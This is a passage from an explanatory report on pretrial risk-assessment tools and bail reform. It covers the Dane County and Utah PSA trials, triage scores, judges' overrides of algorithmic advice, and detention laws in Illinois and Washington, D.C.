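The PSA could be useful even if its average effect were zero, if it made the judge more lenient with safe people and stricter with risky ones. Imai and colleagues looked for this pattern and found only hints of it. With the PSA, the judge seemed more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men. Women got a signature bond in 79% of cases without the PSA and 84% with it, but the data included only 400 women, so that gap could also be due to chance. The PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

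Imai and colleagues also worked out the best decision for each kind of case, varying how much weight they gave to preventing a new crime relative to avoiding needless harshness. The risk score's recommendations were too severe unless preventing a new crime was given enough weight. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, is consistent with this. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the recommendations alone would have produced more mistakes about reoffending than the judge made, including more needless cash bail.

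The Dane County result conflicts less with the New York study than it seems to, because the New York researchers could set the model's threshold to match the judges' jail rate, while Dane County's recommendation came with a threshold already built in. If officials draw up a strict table, even a good score will produce many needless restrictions, which the county could correct by changing the table.

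### The Utah trial

The Utah trial behind *Triage Score* was about five times as large, with 9,855 first-arrest cases from four counties. It randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. It excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Without seeing the PSA, they required cash bail in about four out of five cases, while it recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds. The figures below are calculated from the shares that Imai, Shin and colleagues published.

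| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| No cash bail, when the PSA recommended that | 20% | 28% |
| No cash bail, when the PSA recommended something stricter | 15% | 16% |
| New arrest or citation within two years | 16% | 17% |

The PSA changed judges' decisions in Utah. The share of people who avoided cash bail rose by about five percentage points, far more than chance would explain, and nearly all of the increase came in cases where the PSA recommended no cash bail. Utah's judges may have been easier to influence than Dane County's because they decided from a paper file, without hearing from lawyers, and because they were stricter to begin with. Dane County's judge already gave most people a signature bond.

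New arrests rose by about 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. If the rise is real, it means one extra arrest over two years for about every six people who avoided cash bail. To weigh that, a court would need to know how many of those six would otherwise have stayed in jail, and for how long, since someone whose family pays bail the same evening loses money but spends little time in jail.

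### Estimating what a stricter decision would change

Some people pay cash bail and go home, so the gain from requiring it depends on how far it lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the chance of a new arrest without cash bail and p₁ the chance with it. If requiring cash bail does as much harm as c new crimes, it is worthwhile when

**p₀ − p₁ > c.**

When the stricter decision prevents all crime, p₁ is zero and this becomes the original rule.

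Suppose two people each have a 30% risk without cash bail. Cash bail would lower the first person's risk to 10% and the second person's to 28%. If c is 0.1, a court should require bail only for the first person. A risk score can't distinguish between them because it gives both 30%.

Imai, Shin and colleagues call a score that uses both risks a triage score. They sort people into four types by what would happen under each decision:

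| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest without cash bail** | Safe | Backlash |
| **New arrest without cash bail** | Preventable | Hopeless |

"Backlash" covers people whom cash bail would push into crime, perhaps because they would lose a job. The gain, p₀ − p₁, is the share of preventable people minus the share of backlash people. Nobody can tell which type a given person is, but a researcher can estimate both risks, p₀ and p₁, from people with similar files who received different decisions. The researchers used a language model to turn the arresting officers' written statements in Utah into numbers so that they could compare them.

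To judge decisions, they assumed a set of values. A new crime after release without cash bail costs 1. Requiring cash bail costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1. A new crime after cash bail costs k, also between 0 and 1, because officials may feel worse about a crime by someone they let go. They also added a penalty for regret, r, which applies when the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have had no new arrest without it. A similar penalty, r times k, applies when the judge doesn't require cash bail and the person would have had no new arrest with it. From these assumptions it follows that cash bail is the better choice when

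**p₀ − kp₁ > [c + r(1 − k)] / (1 + r).**

With no regret and k equal to 1, this is the rule above. The regret penalty can push the threshold either way. Here it is when cash bail costs 0.2:

| | No regret | Regret of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes after cash bail count for nothing (k = 0) | p₀ above 20% | p₀ above 47% |
| Crimes after cash bail count in full (k = 1) | p₀ − p₁ above 20% | p₀ − p₁ above 13% |

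In the second row, regret makes the court stricter. A safe person would have had no new arrest under either decision, so the penalty applies to both and cancels out. That leaves an extra penalty for failing to prevent a preventable arrest and another for causing a backlash. A county that added regret to discourage needless cash bail could therefore require cash bail more often.

Giving later crimes full weight is also easier to defend, since a victim suffers just as much whether or not the attacker had posted bail. Giving them less weight protects officials from blame without making anyone safer.

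Imai, Shin and colleagues tried many combinations of these values instead of choosing one. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of other values for which judges did better with the PSA than without it. This is to be expected, because the PSA had made judges more lenient. They also searched for the best rule that uses at most two yes-or-no questions about each person. Depending on the values, this rule required cash bail more or less often than judges did. They have not built a triage score for courts to use.

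Such a score would also be harder to check than the PSA. An analyst can test p₀ by counting new arrests among people released without cash bail. Testing p₀ − p₁ requires comparing two groups, and any hidden difference between them would bias the estimate.

### Why scores have changed so little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give most weight to the Wisconsin trial. The older evidence is more favourable but weaker. One meta-analysis of 22 studies found that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, which would lower a jail rate of 50% to about 39%. By the meta-analysis's own rating, this evidence is weak, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Counties that adopt a risk tool also often change their bail rules at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison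 can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

The Utah result suggests that the effect depends on how judges were already making decisions, though it doesn't overturn this conclusion. A five-percentage-point increase in the share of people avoiding cash bail is modest, but it could affect thousands of cases in a large county.

The effects are small partly because judges often depart from the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the Wisconsin trial followed the PSA about 70% of the time, but the judges may have made some of those decisions without it. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA agreed with it in 48% of cases, compared with 42% for judges who didn't see it, so the PSA can have caused only a small part of that agreement.

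When judges override the score, they don't seem, on the whole, to be acting on useful information it leaves out, such as a threat. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a US city and finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

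A few judges did better, and their decisions suggest what useful discretion looks like. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the more successful judges were less likely to release people when the case file showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or be arrested. The study included only 62 judges, and only a handful did better, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

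A better first step than requiring judges to follow the table would be to make them record a reason for each departure. The county could then check which reasons go with more accurate decisions and whether the departures show bias. Requiring judges to follow the table would also bind the few who improve on it, and it would remove the only safeguard when the table is too strict. In Virginia, where judges used a risk tool in sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that departures tended to lengthen sentences for Black people, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The tool's influence there also faded over time, so a trial that ends after a year or two may overstate the lasting effect.

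### Illinois: a hearing instead of a price

Some legislatures limit detention to certain charges and require a hearing, without using a risk score. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023 under the Pretrial Fairness Act, which also limited the charges for which a court can detain someone. To detain a person, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is a danger to the public or is likely to flee, and that no lesser condition would be enough (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025, *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*).

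This is close to the open decision that reformers wanted, since nobody stays in jail just because they can't pay. But the Act doesn't set how large a danger must be to justify detention. Prosecutors decide when to request detention and judges decide when to grant it, and the rates of requests and approvals varied widely between counties in the first year. Two people with the same risk and the same charge may therefore face different thresholds.

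In the Act's first year, the average number of people in jail fell by 14% in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in other urban counties, and by 25% in rural counties. By July 2025, the number of people in jail before trial was still lower statewide than before the Act, but much of the early drop had reversed. In Cook, Lake and Kane counties, the number was higher than before the Act.

Olson and colleagues suspect that part of the rebound comes from people who broke their release conditions, though they had not yet confirmed this with court data. The strict standard applies to the first detention decision, and courts can jail people for later violations much more easily. They can jail someone for up to 30 days for missing a hearing. At the values used earlier, 30 days of detention costs about $10,400 and a missed hearing about $518, so a 30-day sanction would have to prevent around 20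 missed hearings to be worth its cost. If a legislature sets a high threshold for detention at the start of a case but a low one for later violations, courts may jail many of the same people a few weeks later.

The Act's effect on supervision is also unclear. The total number of people in jail or under supervision before trial rose by 17%, and in rural counties the number under supervision rose by 138% between July 2023 and July 2025. Olson and colleagues attribute much of this growth to a new state office that began offering supervision in 2023, in counties where most judges had never had that option. Supervision saves money and does less harm when it replaces jail, but it adds a cost and gives people more rules to break when they would otherwise have gone home with no conditions. The population totals don't separate these two groups or include new crimes, so they don't establish whether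 the Act's benefits exceed its costs.

### The District of Columbia: a presumption by charge

In 2024, a Washington, D.C., law known as Secure DC expanded the list of charges for which judges start from a presumption that the accused should stay in jail. For those charges, the presumption lowers the threshold for detention without specifying what it is, because the accused now stays in jail in doubtful cases instead of going home.

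The expansion was due to expire at the end of 2026. According to the ACLU of DC's *ACLU-D.C. to the D.C. Council* (2026), the Supporting Survivors Omnibus Amendment Act, a bill mainly about domestic violence, would make it permanent for both adults and young people. The ACLU of DC, a civil liberties group, opposes the change.

The D.C. Council had not taken its final vote on the bill containing the detention provision by December 7, 2026. Nearly all bills need two votes, and the early December meeting was the last chance for a bill to get its first (Gibson, 2026, *Packed Agenda Keeps Productive Council Burning the Midnight Oil*). *Tell DC Council*, Free DC's campaign page against the provision, gives December 15 as the date of the second vote, which implies that the bill passed its first. December 15 is also the Council's deadline for the two-year session. Any bill that has not passed by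 then has to start again (Koma, 2026, *Eviction reform, online casinos, and more on the D.C. Council's year-end agenda*).

The ACLU of DC supports its case with figures from the city's pretrial agency. In the 2025 fiscal year, 88% of people on release had no new arrest, and fewer than 1% had a new arrest for a violent offence. These rearrest rates are low, but they leave out the people whom the presumption kept in jail.

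The group also cites a finding that three days in jail can raise the risk of a new arrest by 45%. That figure may be too high if it comes from comparing people by how long they were held. But the evidence from Philadelphia and Miami supports the weaker claim that detention can increase later crime.

The evidence for the presumption is also incomplete. In New Mexico, the seriousness of the charge predicted new violence poorly, and a presumption treats everyone with the same charge alike. To find out whether the District is different, the Council would need the rates of new violent arrests among people who faced the listed charges and were released before the 2024 law took effect.
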